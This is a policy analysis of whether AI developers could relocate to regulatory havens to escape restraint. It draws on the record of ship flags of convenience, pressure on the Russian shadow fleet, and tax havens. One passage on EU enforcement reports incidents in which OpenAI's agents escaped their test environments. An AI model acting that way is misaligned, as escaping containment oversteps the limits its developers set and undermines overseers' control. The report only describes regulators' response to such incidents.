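# Regulatory havens for AI developers: whether firms could relocate to escape restraint, and what pressure on host states would do

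## What an AI developer would have to move, and which states could still reach it

A regulatory haven is a state that attracts an activity from another state by restraining it less. Shipowners have long registered vessels under flags of convenience in countries with which they have little connection, and wealthy people and companies keep money in offshore centres. Now that governments have begun to write rules for artificial intelligence, the question is whether an AI developer restrained in one country could carry on in a more permissive one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term "regulatory arbitrage" for firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. It lists the practice among the problems that countries find harder to address without strong coordination. It also lists the drawbacks of coordination, which are that countries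 give up some sovereignty and some freedom to experiment with rules, and that negotiation takes years.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, described a hypothetical firm that wants to sway an election in a neighbouring country with machine-written misinformation, which the law at home may forbid. To escape that law, a holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from a firm in Ireland and runs it in a data centre it leases in Brazil. The training data come from a country with little online privacy protection, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum, a security scholar and former intelligence analyst, took the pattern from money laundering. He expected regulators to struggle to see where the forbidden step occurs once ownership and control are spread over so many countries. He also expected American states to compete as domestic havens, as Delaware does for incorporation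 and South Dakota for trusts.

The example fits some AI businesses better than others. Nussbaum's firm licenses a model that somebody else built, and he conceded that the most effective systems were large and expensive and belonged to companies with much to lose. His forecast depends on models becoming smaller and cheaper. That may well happen for models used in the kind of misuse he describes, but frontier projects, which try to build AI systems at or beyond the level of the most capable that exist, have become more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that development costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, a rate at which the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Nussbaum also reasoned that if shipowners could evade rules with objects as large and trackable as ships, owners of digital assets could do so more easily.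 But a data centre, unlike a reflagged ship, stays in one place, on some state's territory and usually on its power grid.

### Jurisdiction shopping, withholding and smuggling

A restraint here is any state measure a developer may want to escape: a safety law, a licence, a pause, an export control, or coercion over how its models are used. Jurisdiction shopping is choosing where to place a company or its parts based on which state's rules will apply.

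A state can be a developer's home, host or market. The home state is where its founders set it up and where it has most of its staff, capital and assets. The host state is where a frontier project runs, and it may also be the home state. A market state has customers the developer wants to serve and can set conditions for access to them. The United States is all three for OpenAI and Anthropic, while most countries are only markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and finds that each has to govern models made elsewhere by companies it can neither license nor tax.

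Lancieri's *AI regulation* treats the contest between a government and a technology company as a game in three steps. First, the government decides whether to regulate conduct it thinks is harmful to its citizens. The company then adapts its product or tries to evade the rule through regulatory arbitrage. Finally, the government tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. The game can end in no regulation, compliance, successful evasion, or the company's exit from the country.

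Exit in Lancieri's sense can simply mean withholding a product, which is easy to mistake for jurisdiction shopping. When OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy, a case Nussbaum mentions, it moved nothing. A developer that withholds a product loses sales, and the activity stops in the state that objected to it, whereas successful jurisdiction shopping lets the activity continue under another state's rules.

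Smuggling differs from jurisdiction shopping because the smuggler breaks a rule that still applies to him and relies on concealment. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, Chinese clients have leased, copied or smuggled them in large quantities. Carrying a banned chip across the border is smuggling, while renting time on the same chip in a third country is jurisdiction shopping if no rule forbids the rental, because the client has placed its computation where a weaker rule applies.

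### The parts of a developer

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper on cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, distinguishes developers that relocate their businesses from those that only shift their workloads, or computing jobs, to places with lower standards. OpenAI has described shifting workloads as ordinary practice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes its submission to a British consultation, which refers to companies "making strategic decisions on where to train models". A developer can be divided further into its legal seat, staff, compute, model weights, capital and customers.

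A company can change its legal seat within months, and the change is visible in company registers. The move can cost millions, as Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* reported in September 2026, and it may not put a company or its founders beyond their home state's reach. Manus, a start-up from Wuhan, moved its registration to Singapore in 2025 to sidestep American rules on investment in Chinese AI, which opened the way for Meta to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered the companies to unwind the deal. Hindustan Times reports that the authorities temporarily barred Manus's founders from leaving China and that the firm announced a return to "independent operations".

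Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are the fastest thing to move and attract the least notice. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in under half an hour. Sending the weights copies them, so a home state can lose control of them even if the original stays on its soil. China passed laws in 2026 that ban the export of frontier models and source code. Customs officers won't see such files cross the border, so a ban like this has to be enforced mainly through the people and companies that hold them.

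A state would struggle to stop one of those people from leaving, but moving a whole laboratory requires visas, housing and each employee's consent, and competitors will hear of the plan. Several founders who had recently arrived in Singapore told Hindustan Times that they would not return to China, citing reports that the authorities there had extended travel restrictions on AI researchers and executives to their relatives. A company can also register in one country and have its work done in another. One Singapore-registered company that works on optical character recognition leaves most of its engineering to contractors in Chengdu. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* forecasts that as companies come to depend less on specialised human work, they will choose locations by the supply of computing power for running models, the regulatory approach and the price of electricity.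 If that is right, today's talent clusters will matter less and access to chips even more.

Compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them, is the slowest part to move and the hardest to hide. In March 2026, when some Europeans hoped to attract Anthropic, Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* called frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single 2.2-gigawatt project, while EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, had roughly 57,000 accelerators in all its public AI compute. Chips differ in power, so the counts compare only roughly, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that EuroHPC had far less capacity. A developer can shift a workload within days if it can rent existing capacity elsewhere, but building that capacity takes years, and a gigawatt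 power supply is easy to see. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* similarly argues that a company would have to move its chips and data out of the country almost alone, because the American firms that might help would face legal penalties too.

A frontier developer could move its cash quickly, but it also needs investors who will keep funding it for years, and it has to seek them publicly. Leicht argued that relocation would force Anthropic to restart its preparations for a stock-market listing, on an exchange with less capital. Anthropic has since gone public, in a November 2026 offering that Hindustan Times calls record-breaking, and would now have to persuade its shareholders before any move. American capital is a strong draw for smaller companies too. The managers of the character-recognition company think investors would value it ten to fifteen times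 higher in America than in China.

A developer that relocates must either abandon its existing customers or serve them from abroad, and the countries where those customers are can require it to follow their rules as a condition of serving them. A country that offers only a permissive company register therefore has little to give a frontier project, which also needs many chips, the electricity to run them, investors who accept the location, and access to buyers elsewhere.

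### The grounds on which a state claims authority

A state's clearest claim is over what is on its territory, where its police can enter a data centre and its officials can order the power cut. It also has a claim, based on nationality, over its citizens and companies formed under its law when they act abroad. It can claim authority over foreign conduct that has effects on its territory, and it can attach conditions to technology it exports and try to enforce them wherever the technology ends up.

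The EU's AI Act shows how far jurisdiction based on local effects can extend. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some scholars read the Act's scope provisions as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding it by relocating themselves or their models. A newer rule works similarly, applying wherever the developer is based. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned anyone from placing on the EU market, putting into service or using in the EU an AI system that generates non-consensual intimate imagery. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

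Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of a dispute over how much such rules change a developer's conduct elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is divisible, because a company can keep the same trained model everywhere and vary the documentation, giving Europeans the full set of risk assessments and others less, at little extra cost. Iradukunda (2025) holds that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs so much that the code becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it. They differ less on frontier models, where Christoph allows that risk mitigation may eventually require changes to the model. If Christoph's general account is right, a developer in a haven could sell to Europe and leave most of its work unchanged, but if Iradukunda is right, European rules would still shape the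 model it built there.

Export controls matter most for chips. Leicht thinks that if Anthropic became a foreign firm, the US government could use them to keep the company's chips in the country and cut off its remote access to them. Washington used a related power in a directive of 12 June, which blocked non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models.

States' claims over a developer can overlap. Suppose a company registered in the United States trains a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, on chips exported under an American licence, and plans to sell the model in Europe. Malaysia can claim authority over the training run because it takes place there. The United States has two claims, one through the company's nationality and one through the chips. The EU can set conditions that the finished model must meet, some of which the company can satisfy only during training, but it cannot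 stop the training itself. If the company moves its registration to Singapore, the American claim based on nationality weakens, but the one based on the chips remains. Malaysia and the EU keep their claims, and Singapore gains one. To escape all of these claims, the company would need different chips, a different host country and different customers.

A state's claim over a developer is only as strong as its means of enforcing it. Malaysia controls the data centre itself, while in most real cases the United States can reach the company's staff, bank accounts and other data centres. The EU controls access to several hundred million customers, but it loses most of its leverage if a developer decides it can do without them.

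### Restraint at the end of 2026

The EU has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, a Commission spokesman said it could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

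The pressure has grown since October. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such incidents, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten* later relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission intends to open formal investigations, perhaps not before January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were reviewing the companies' answers. The Act has exemptions for research, but according to the report, the Commission might treat the incidents as poor risk assessment within internal research. If that theory succeeded, a market state would have extended its authority to work that American companies do before release.

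The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 fill part of the gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all three require developers to assess their models' dangerous capabilities, take steps against catastrophic harm, and adopt and publish a safety framework. Illinois also requires evaluation by an outside party. None of the three requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required this "kill switch". In October, Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block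 risky AI models*, 2026). A company that lobbies its home state for stricter rules is probably not planning to leave to escape them, though established firms can also gain from rules that burden newcomers.

The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Because the promises are voluntary, a developer would not need to relocate to escape them. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met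 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22% of the relevant provisions are legally binding, and none outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Many states are therefore already permissive, so a lack of rules cannot by itself explain where frontier projects settle. An opinion piece in Observer (2026) argues that companies care more about how predictable a regime is than how strict it is, because they can plan around a demanding statute but not around an official's sudden decision. The argument is plausible, but the piece offers no data on where companies went.

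Some restrictions apply only to compute. In the November midterm elections, American voters approved local moratoriums and restrictions on data centres, and several winning candidates had campaigned for more. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres. One executive he interviewed expected "diversification, not an exodus", with some computing going abroad while the capital and the customers stay.

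Restraint can also push a developer towards less caution. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a conflict with the company over the military use of its models. Leicht explains that the label would bar Anthropic from contracts with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. A firm pressed by a government in this way to loosen its safeguards might seek a haven in a country that would let it keep them.

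The first remaining question is whether frontier developers can leave, and what they can take with them, given the home state's exit control, which is its power to stop a company, its technology or its assets from leaving. The second is what happens if other states use host-state deterrence, threatening a state with harm so that it refuses or stops a project on its territory. The project might then end, or it might start again elsewhere, which is called displacement.

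## The record of shipping: flags of convenience and pressure on flag states

For about a century, shipowners have been choosing which country regulates them. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have pressed the countries that sell flag registrations to turn away tankers carrying Russian oil. Shipping therefore offers evidence on how regulatory havens work and what happens when other states press them.

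### How an open registry works

Every ship has to fly a country's flag, and on the high seas it is subject to that country's rules on safety, labour and pollution. Ships used to fly the flag of their owner's country. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey 2020) notes that until recent decades a Greek firm's ship almost automatically flew the Greek flag.

A state with an open registry accepts ships whose owners have no connection with it. The owner pays a fee and meets a few conditions, such as a limit on the ship's age, and the registry issues the papers. A Greek group can therefore own a Liberian-flagged ship that has no Liberian crew or financing and never calls at a Liberian port. Maritime law forbids ships from changing flag during a voyage, but a ship can stop in a third country to do so. The tanker Hyperion, which took the Russian flag in December 2025, may have called at Cartagena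 in Colombia for this purpose, according to gCaptain's *Second Shadow Tanker Off Venezuela Reflags to Russia, Testing U.S. Seizure Policy* (2026).

The owner can pay less tax and hire a crew without following its home country's labour law. Safety and environmental rules may be lighter, and outsiders may find it hard to learn who owns the ship. The registry state earns revenue and attracts some professional work without needing shipowners of its own, as Blueconomy's *La Liberia conquista i mari* (2026) explains. Often the state does not run the registry itself, and American companies manage those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

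The use of flags of convenience began in the 1920s, when American owners started to register ships in Panama. According to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the London security think tank RUSI, these ships could go on serving alcohol to passengers during Prohibition. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American owners used the Panamanian flag to supply the European allies, because the Neutrality Act kept US-flagged ships out of the war zone. Both restrictions applied to ships under the American flag, so owners could escape them by registering their ships elsewhere.

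### The "genuine link" and the size of the open registries

Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea confirms each state's right to grant its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 94 obliges the state to exercise effective control over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. These requirements appear to rule out flags of convenience, but legal scholars still disagree about what a genuine link requires. In practice, the flag state, which collects the registration fee, judges whether the link exists.

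No international body can overrule that judgment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has audited all its member states since 2016, but RUSI points out that the audits do not impose binding corrections. In April 2026 the IMO's Legal Committee approved guidelines on verifying owners and sharing information between registries. PortNews' *IMO lists 587 ships under false flags* (2026) describes the guidelines as a response to the lack of any binding international framework for ship registration.

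Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register about 44% of the world's shipping capacity, but the largest shipowners are in Greece, China and Japan. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, lists 447 million deadweight tons under the Liberian flag at the start of 2026, 350 million under Panama's and 318 million under the Marshall Islands'. Deadweight tonnage measures how much ships can carry. The 44% share uses the world total of 2.53 billion deadweight tons that Schuler's *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (2026) reports from UNCTAD. Adding Singapore and Hong Kong brings the share to 58%. Panama has since slipped to third place by gross tonnage, which measures a ship's volume, according to a Lloyd's List ranking reported in Cyprus Mail's *What the world’s biggest ship registry could mean for Cyprus* (2026).

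Vuillemey traced the growth of flags of convenience using a list kept by the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body that campaigns against them. Their share of world tonnage rose from 30.4% in 1980 to 55.1% in 2019. With 15 other open registries included, the share rose from 42.2% to 75.4%. Some of that growth could have come from a shift in which nations own ships, so he also compared the same ships under the same owners over time. Their use of these flags was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in the 2010s than before 1990. Owners' decisions to switch therefore account for a good part of the rise, though probably not all of it.

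### Port state control

A trading country can decide whether a foreign ship may use its ports, even though it cannot choose which flag the ship flies. Governments have used this power to build a system of inspection called port state control, which is a form of enforcement by market states. They organise it through regional agreements, the best known of which is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding between Canada and 26 European countries.

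Each member commits to inspecting a certain share of the foreign ships that call at its ports. Inspectors check a ship against international standards and share the results with the other members. If they find serious defects, they can detain the ship until the owner repairs them or commits to doing so. Detention delays the ship, and because authorities typically publicize it, other ports may become warier of accepting the ship. The members also use inspection results to place each flag on a white, grey or black list. A poor ranking can bring more inspections or a ban for ships under that flag, including well-kept ones, which gives their owners a reason to register elsewhere.

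This has influenced how registries behave. Panama's maritime authority set an age limit in response to finding that cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old accounted for over 70% of detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, according to the shipping journal Lloyd's List. Panama was then on the Paris agreement's grey list and the Tokyo agreement's white list. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) reports that registry growth is concentrating on flags that offer compliance and a white-list record. Liberia is on both white lists, and its fleet grew by 13% in the year to October 2026. Such flags appeal to owners who want to avoid thorough inspections and the resulting delays, according to Blueconomy.

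Vuillemey found that in the three months after a detention, the probability that a ship passed to a new registered owner rose by about 1.7 percentage points, while the probability that its ultimate owner changed rose by only 1.0. The gap suggests that some shipping groups kept the ship but moved it to another subsidiary, where a future claim would reach fewer of their assets. Because inspectors check only some ships at any time, he treats the exact date of a detention as close to random, which makes it more plausible that the detention caused the change. He did not test how many accidents the inspections prevented.

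Inspectors also cannot act against a ship that avoids their ports. RUSI notes that port authorities cannot stop a registry from issuing flags or prevent an expelled ship from joining another registry.

### Ships at the end of their lives

Vuillemey wanted to know whether shipping companies had reorganised themselves to avoid regulation and the cost of accidents, or for some other reason. His main sample is 1,715 merchant ships of more than 50,000 gross tons that ceased operations between 2000 and 2019. For each ship he collected the full monthly history of flags, names, owners, operators and inspections, for a total of 468,701 observations.

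Vuillemey first looked at who owned 29,691 ships active in September 2020, and found that about 90% of the registered owners were companies with a single ship. If such a ship spills its oil, the victims can usually claim only against the company that owns it, whose main asset may have sunk. The parent group keeps its other ships. Vuillemey then compared ships within the same group in the same month. Larger and older ships were more likely to be owned by a separate company, as were single-hulled ships, which are more prone to oil spills. Tax or convenience does not easily explain this pattern, since those motives would apply to the safer ships too.

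His evidence on why owners choose flags of convenience is weaker, but it fits the view that they do so to cut costs. Owners were more likely to adopt one when freight rates were low, a result that was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test. They also reflagged more often in the three months after losing another ship at sea, when money was presumably tight. But the increase in reflagging to flags of convenience in particular was significant only at the 10% level, and only on the narrower list of such flags.

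The clearest evasion came at the end of a ship's life. Nearly all the ships in the sample ended up on beaches in South Asia, where workers break them up by hand and toxic waste runs into the sea. Many owners sold their ships shortly beforehand to specialised buyers, who changed the flag for the final trip. Vuillemey calls any flag adopted in a ship's last three months a "last-voyage flag". The share of broken-up ships with such a flag was 4.9% in 2000, zero in 2005 and 55.2% in 2019. Palau, a Pacific state with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants and a tiny share of the world fleet, supplied 59.5% of these flags in 2019.

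EU law can give owners a reason to change a ship's flag before its last voyage. Since the end of 2018, large commercial ships under an EU flag have had to be recycled at approved yards, and an owner can avoid this rule by switching to a non-EU flag first. Vuillemey concludes that this considerably limits the rule's scope. His paper is a discussion paper and covers only large ships that have left service, so its findings may not apply equally to smaller or newer vessels. Within those limits, it is good evidence that avoiding liability was a major reason the industry organised itself as it did.

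### The shadow fleet and pressure on flag states

The shadow fleet consists of tankers, mostly old and with hidden owners, that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. North Korea and Iran used such ships for years, and the fleet grew sharply after 2022, when Western countries restricted Russian oil exports. Western countries have since sanctioned hundreds of these ships and asked flag states to remove them from their registries. The pressure on flag states has been mild, relying mainly on diplomacy, help with building up registries' capacity, and sanctions against a company that runs registries.

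Many registries gave in to pressure. RUSI reports that Panama has removed more than 650 vessels since 2019 following diplomatic engagement. Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, the Russian state shipping company, but Gabon quickly registered them. Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, ran Gabon's registry. Other small registries, including those of Cameroon, Comoros, Gambia and Sierra Leone, also began serving the fleet. A ship could often get a new flag within days, and only 13 registries belonged to the database that lets members warn one another about problem vessels.

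Brunila's *Flags of Deceit* is the first quantitative study of these moves. In February 2026 he took records of 807 sanctioned ships from OpenSanctions, a public database, and could use 797 of them. The records listed each ship's current and past flags. Some ships had several current flags, either because they broadcast more than one identity or because the records were unclear, so he divided each such ship's count among its current flags. He did the same with past flags. The table gives his weighted counts for some of the main registries, leaving out ships that returned to a flag they had flown before.

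| Registry | Sanctioned ships under its flag in February 2026 | Sanctioned ships formerly under its flag |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 157 | 57 |
| Russia | 80 | 4 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
| Malta | 1 | 50 |

Most of the established registries lost ships, while Sierra Leone, Cameroon and Russia gained them. Panama was an exception and still had more of the sanctioned ships than any other country. The average ship in the sample was 20.6 years old, compared with roughly 13 for tankers worldwide, although Brunila found few clear differences in age between flags.

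Brunila's data do not show when a ship changed flag or in what order. A tanker might have left Malta years before the war because its owner sold it, and he thinks real sales explain most of the losses from Germany, Denmark and Greece. The table of where the ships ended up is therefore not enough to show that pressure moved them.

*Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), reports that Barbados and Palau removed all their sanctioned shadow-fleet ships and that Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds from May 2025. Brunila's February count still had about 36 ships under Barbados, so either the removals came later or his source was out of date. In July 2025 the EU and Britain sanctioned Intershipping Services, which also ran the Comoros registry. The briefing also reports that registrations of shadow-fleet ships in Comoros and Gambia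 collapsed within months of their 2025 peaks.

Many ships that lost their flags then sailed under false ones, claiming a registration that did not exist. This left them uninsured and legally stateless, and a warship may board a vessel it suspects of being stateless. After a series of detentions, CREA's count of shadow-fleet ships under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026. Ships outside the Russian trade also use false flags. The IMO's database listed 587 ships of all kinds under false flags in November, according to PortNews.

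Ships moved to Russia's registry to avoid those detentions. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 joined, and 87% of them were already under sanctions. More than half had flown at least one false flag after being sanctioned. They included 41 of the sanctioned ships that Comoros had flagged at its peak and 31 of Gambia's.

One tanker went through nearly every stage. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) lists nine names for it, including Kiwala and Phoenix, and flags including those of Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia and Gabon. In April 2025 Estonia detained the ship under a Djiboutian flag that Djibouti said it had never granted. The ship later claimed the flag of Benin, where it was not registered either. French commandos boarded it, and France released it in October 2025. About three months later it was under the Russian flag.

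American action pushed ships the same way. At least 26 tankers moved to the Russian registry from the start of December 2025 to mid-January 2026, most of them after the United States seized the supertanker Skipper off Venezuela, according to UNN's *"Shadow fleet" seeks protection in Russia after US tanker seizures*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The new flag did not always prevent seizure. The United States seized the Marinera even though it had switched to the Russian flag during a two-week pursuit and Russia had sent a submarine and other naval vessels to escort it, according to Bereziuk's *WSJ*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

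The movement seemed to be ending in June 2026, when only three ships joined the Russian registry according to CREA's figures, but it then sped up. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) cites a Lloyd's List Intelligence count of 86 ships, all linked to the shadow fleet, that took the Russian flag from the start of July to early October, as European authorities stepped up boardings and seizures.

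RUSI judged in 2025 that diplomacy with flag states was getting significant results, but that efforts against the shadow fleet would fail as long as ships could find new flags so easily. It recommended putting more pressure on registries through assessments by the Financial Action Task Force, the international watchdog for money laundering. Later figures fit that judgment fairly well. Several registries stopped serving the fleet almost entirely, but its ships kept finding flags and carrying oil. By the end of June 2026, 72 of the 107 newly Russian ships had delivered €7.5 billion of Russian fossil fuels. None of these studies estimates how much more would have moved without the pressure, so it may have reduced the trade or made it more expensive. The pressure clearly shifted ships from the registries of states that earned only fees from them to the registry of Russia, which has little reason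 to give them up because they carry its exports.

### The case for flags of convenience in AI

Some writers see the open registries as an example to follow. Human Progress' July 2025 article *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* argues that governments should compete for AI companies because competition does more for customers than regulation, just as a fast-food restaurant improves when a rival opens across the street. The article says the US share of the world's registered shipping capacity has fallen from half in the 1950s to 0.57% today, and warns that licensing AI could cause a similar decline. It names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as new flags of convenience for AI start-ups, mainly because of their low taxes and welcoming business rules.

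Competition between registries has not driven all of them to the lowest standards. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, rates flag states on 19 criteria. Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table* reports that none of the five largest open registries has more than one negative mark. The criteria include inspection records and the treaties a state has ratified, so a good score does not prove that a state's ships have few accidents. Still, Liberia's registry has grown faster than its rivals while keeping a good record in port inspections.

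That success depends partly on the inspectors. A well-regarded flag is worth paying for because ports in Europe and Asia make a poorly regarded one expensive to use. Ships on their way to a shipbreaking beach no longer need those ports, and owners turned to Palau's flag for these voyages. A similar market for AI would therefore need strict buyers as well as permissive hosts, and the article does not account for such buyers.

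The restaurant comparison also leaves out harm to people other than the customer. A diner who gets a bad meal can eat elsewhere next time. A registry's customers are shipowners, but an oil spill affects people who had no say in the choice of flag. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz exploded in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month. CREA reports that Russia mounted no salvage operation, which left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the wreck. If an AI system caused damage abroad, its victims could likewise be left to deal with the consequences, particularly if the developer had put the system in a subsidiary with few assets.

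Estonia is a poor example for the article's argument because it belongs to the EU, so a start-up that moves there is directly subject to the AI Act.

### What carries over to AI

A developer's legal seat is the part of its business most like a ship's flag, because it can move while the engineers and chips stay put. A law that applies only to locally registered developers would therefore be about as easy to avoid as the EU's recycling rule. Shipowners' use of one-ship companies applies even more directly to AI, since a developer could place a risky project in a thinly funded subsidiary without leaving its home state.

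Pressure that persuades a host state to act would interrupt an AI project far more seriously than losing a flag interrupts a ship. When Panama strikes a tanker off its register, the tanker is still usable, and its owner can have another flag within days. A data centre is within reach of the host's police and depends on its power grid, so a host that closes it stops the work. To start again, the developer would need chips and a large power supply in another country.

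Persuading the host could be harder, however. A registry that expels a few hundred old tankers loses some fees but may benefit from a better reputation with port inspectors. If a government closed a large data centre, it would lose an investment on its own soil and perhaps an industry it had spent years trying to attract. Barbados and Palau gave way easily, but for this reason they are a poor guide to how a host of frontier AI would respond.

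Market states would also have less leverage over AI developers than they have over shipowners. A cargo ship has to enter port to earn money, and inspectors there can detain it. A developer can sell the use of a model over the internet while the chips stay in the host state, where the market state cannot seize them. The market state has even less leverage over a developer whose main customer is its host government.

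A developer that lost its host state would also have fewer places to go than a shipowner would. Vuillemey's broader list contains 50 flags of convenience, and a state needs little more than an office and a willing contractor to add another. Far fewer states have the chips and electricity for a frontier project. The Russian case suggests that the hardest refuge to close would be a state that wanted the project for its own purposes. It would have the same reason to protect the project that Russia has to protect its tankers, and unlike a registry state, it would have the machines on its own territory.

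## The record of offshore finance and internet businesses

When a shipowner changes flag, the ship keeps sailing. A company that uses a tax haven may change even less, because it can report its taxable profit in another country while its staff, offices and customers stay where they are. Governments have pressed havens to change their practices since the late 1990s, and banks report their deposits, so economists have been able to track the movement of money in some detail. Two internet businesses were more ambitious. HavenCo set up on a North Sea platform whose occupants claimed it was a country, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance claimed to have no headquarters.

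### Profits that move and businesses that stay

A tax haven is a country or territory with very low tax rates and other rules meant to attract foreign investors. Dharmapala and Hines (2006), in *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?*, describe several ways for a multinational company to use one. A subsidiary in the haven can lend money to the group's businesses elsewhere, which deduct the interest from their taxable profit. It can buy goods or services at a low price from a sister company in a high-tax country. It can also own a patent or software and charge the rest of the group for using it.

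Suppose a software group makes a yearly profit of $100 million in a country that taxes profit at 25%. It owes $25 million in tax. The group then sets up a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% tax rate and transfers the rights to its software there. The company at home pays the subsidiary a licence fee of $80 million a year to use the software. Because the fee counts as a cost, the profit at home falls to $20 million and the tax on it to $5 million. The subsidiary pays $4 million in tax on the fee. The group has cut its yearly tax bill from $25 million to $9 million without moving any of its programmers.

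The arrangement depends on the price charged for the rights. OECD governments require related companies to charge each other what unrelated ones would pay, but officials have little to compare the price with if nobody outside the group has ever bought the rights. Dharmapala and Hines note that companies can therefore legally adjust such prices to save tax.

An AI developer could transfer legal ownership of its model weights to a subsidiary in a tax haven. Its tax bill would fall, but it would still train its models in the same data centres and under the same safety laws. The profits that companies report in havens are therefore poor evidence on whether a frontier project would move.

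Evidence on real investment is more relevant. In the older studies that Dharmapala and Hines review, cutting a country's tax rate by a tenth, for example from 35% to 31.5%, was associated with about 6% more foreign investment, and newer studies find larger effects. Haven economies also grew by 3.3% a year per person between 1982 and 1999, compared with 1.4% worldwide, though some of that growth may exist mostly on paper. Companies do move real activity for a financial advantage. But these studies measure how much investment a country attracts, which can rise when companies build new plants there without moving their existing operations.

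### Why havens tend to be well governed

Only about 15% of countries are tax havens, which is puzzling if becoming one pays so well. To find out how havens differ from other countries, Dharmapala and Hines started with a list of 41 that had low business taxes in 1982 and that several authoritative sources had identified as havens. They compared havens with other countries using a governance index, which averages scores for political stability, government effectiveness, the rule of law, control of corruption, and "voice and accountability", a measure of political freedom. The index covers 209 countries and territories, 33 of them havens.

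The havens were small and rich, as expected. Only eight of the 39 with population figures had more than a million people. The havens were also well governed, averaging 0.73 on a scale where the world average is zero and most countries fall between −1 and 1, compared with −0.13 for other countries. Dharmapala and Hines estimated how governance affects the probability of being a haven, allowing for income, population, region, distance from the main sources of capital and a few other factors. For a typical country with under a million people, the probability rose from 24% to 63% as governance improved from Brazil's level to Portugal's.

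Success as a haven may improve a country's government, rather than good government making a country more likely to become a haven. *Which countries become tax havens?* tested this using the origin of each country's commercial law, which usually long predates modern taxes, to pick out differences in governance that haven status could not have caused. The relationship between governance and haven status remained. The test assumes that legal origin influences tax policy only through governance, but former British territories may also have old banking ties to London. The abstract of the 2009 journal version calls the relationship an "association", and that seems accurate.

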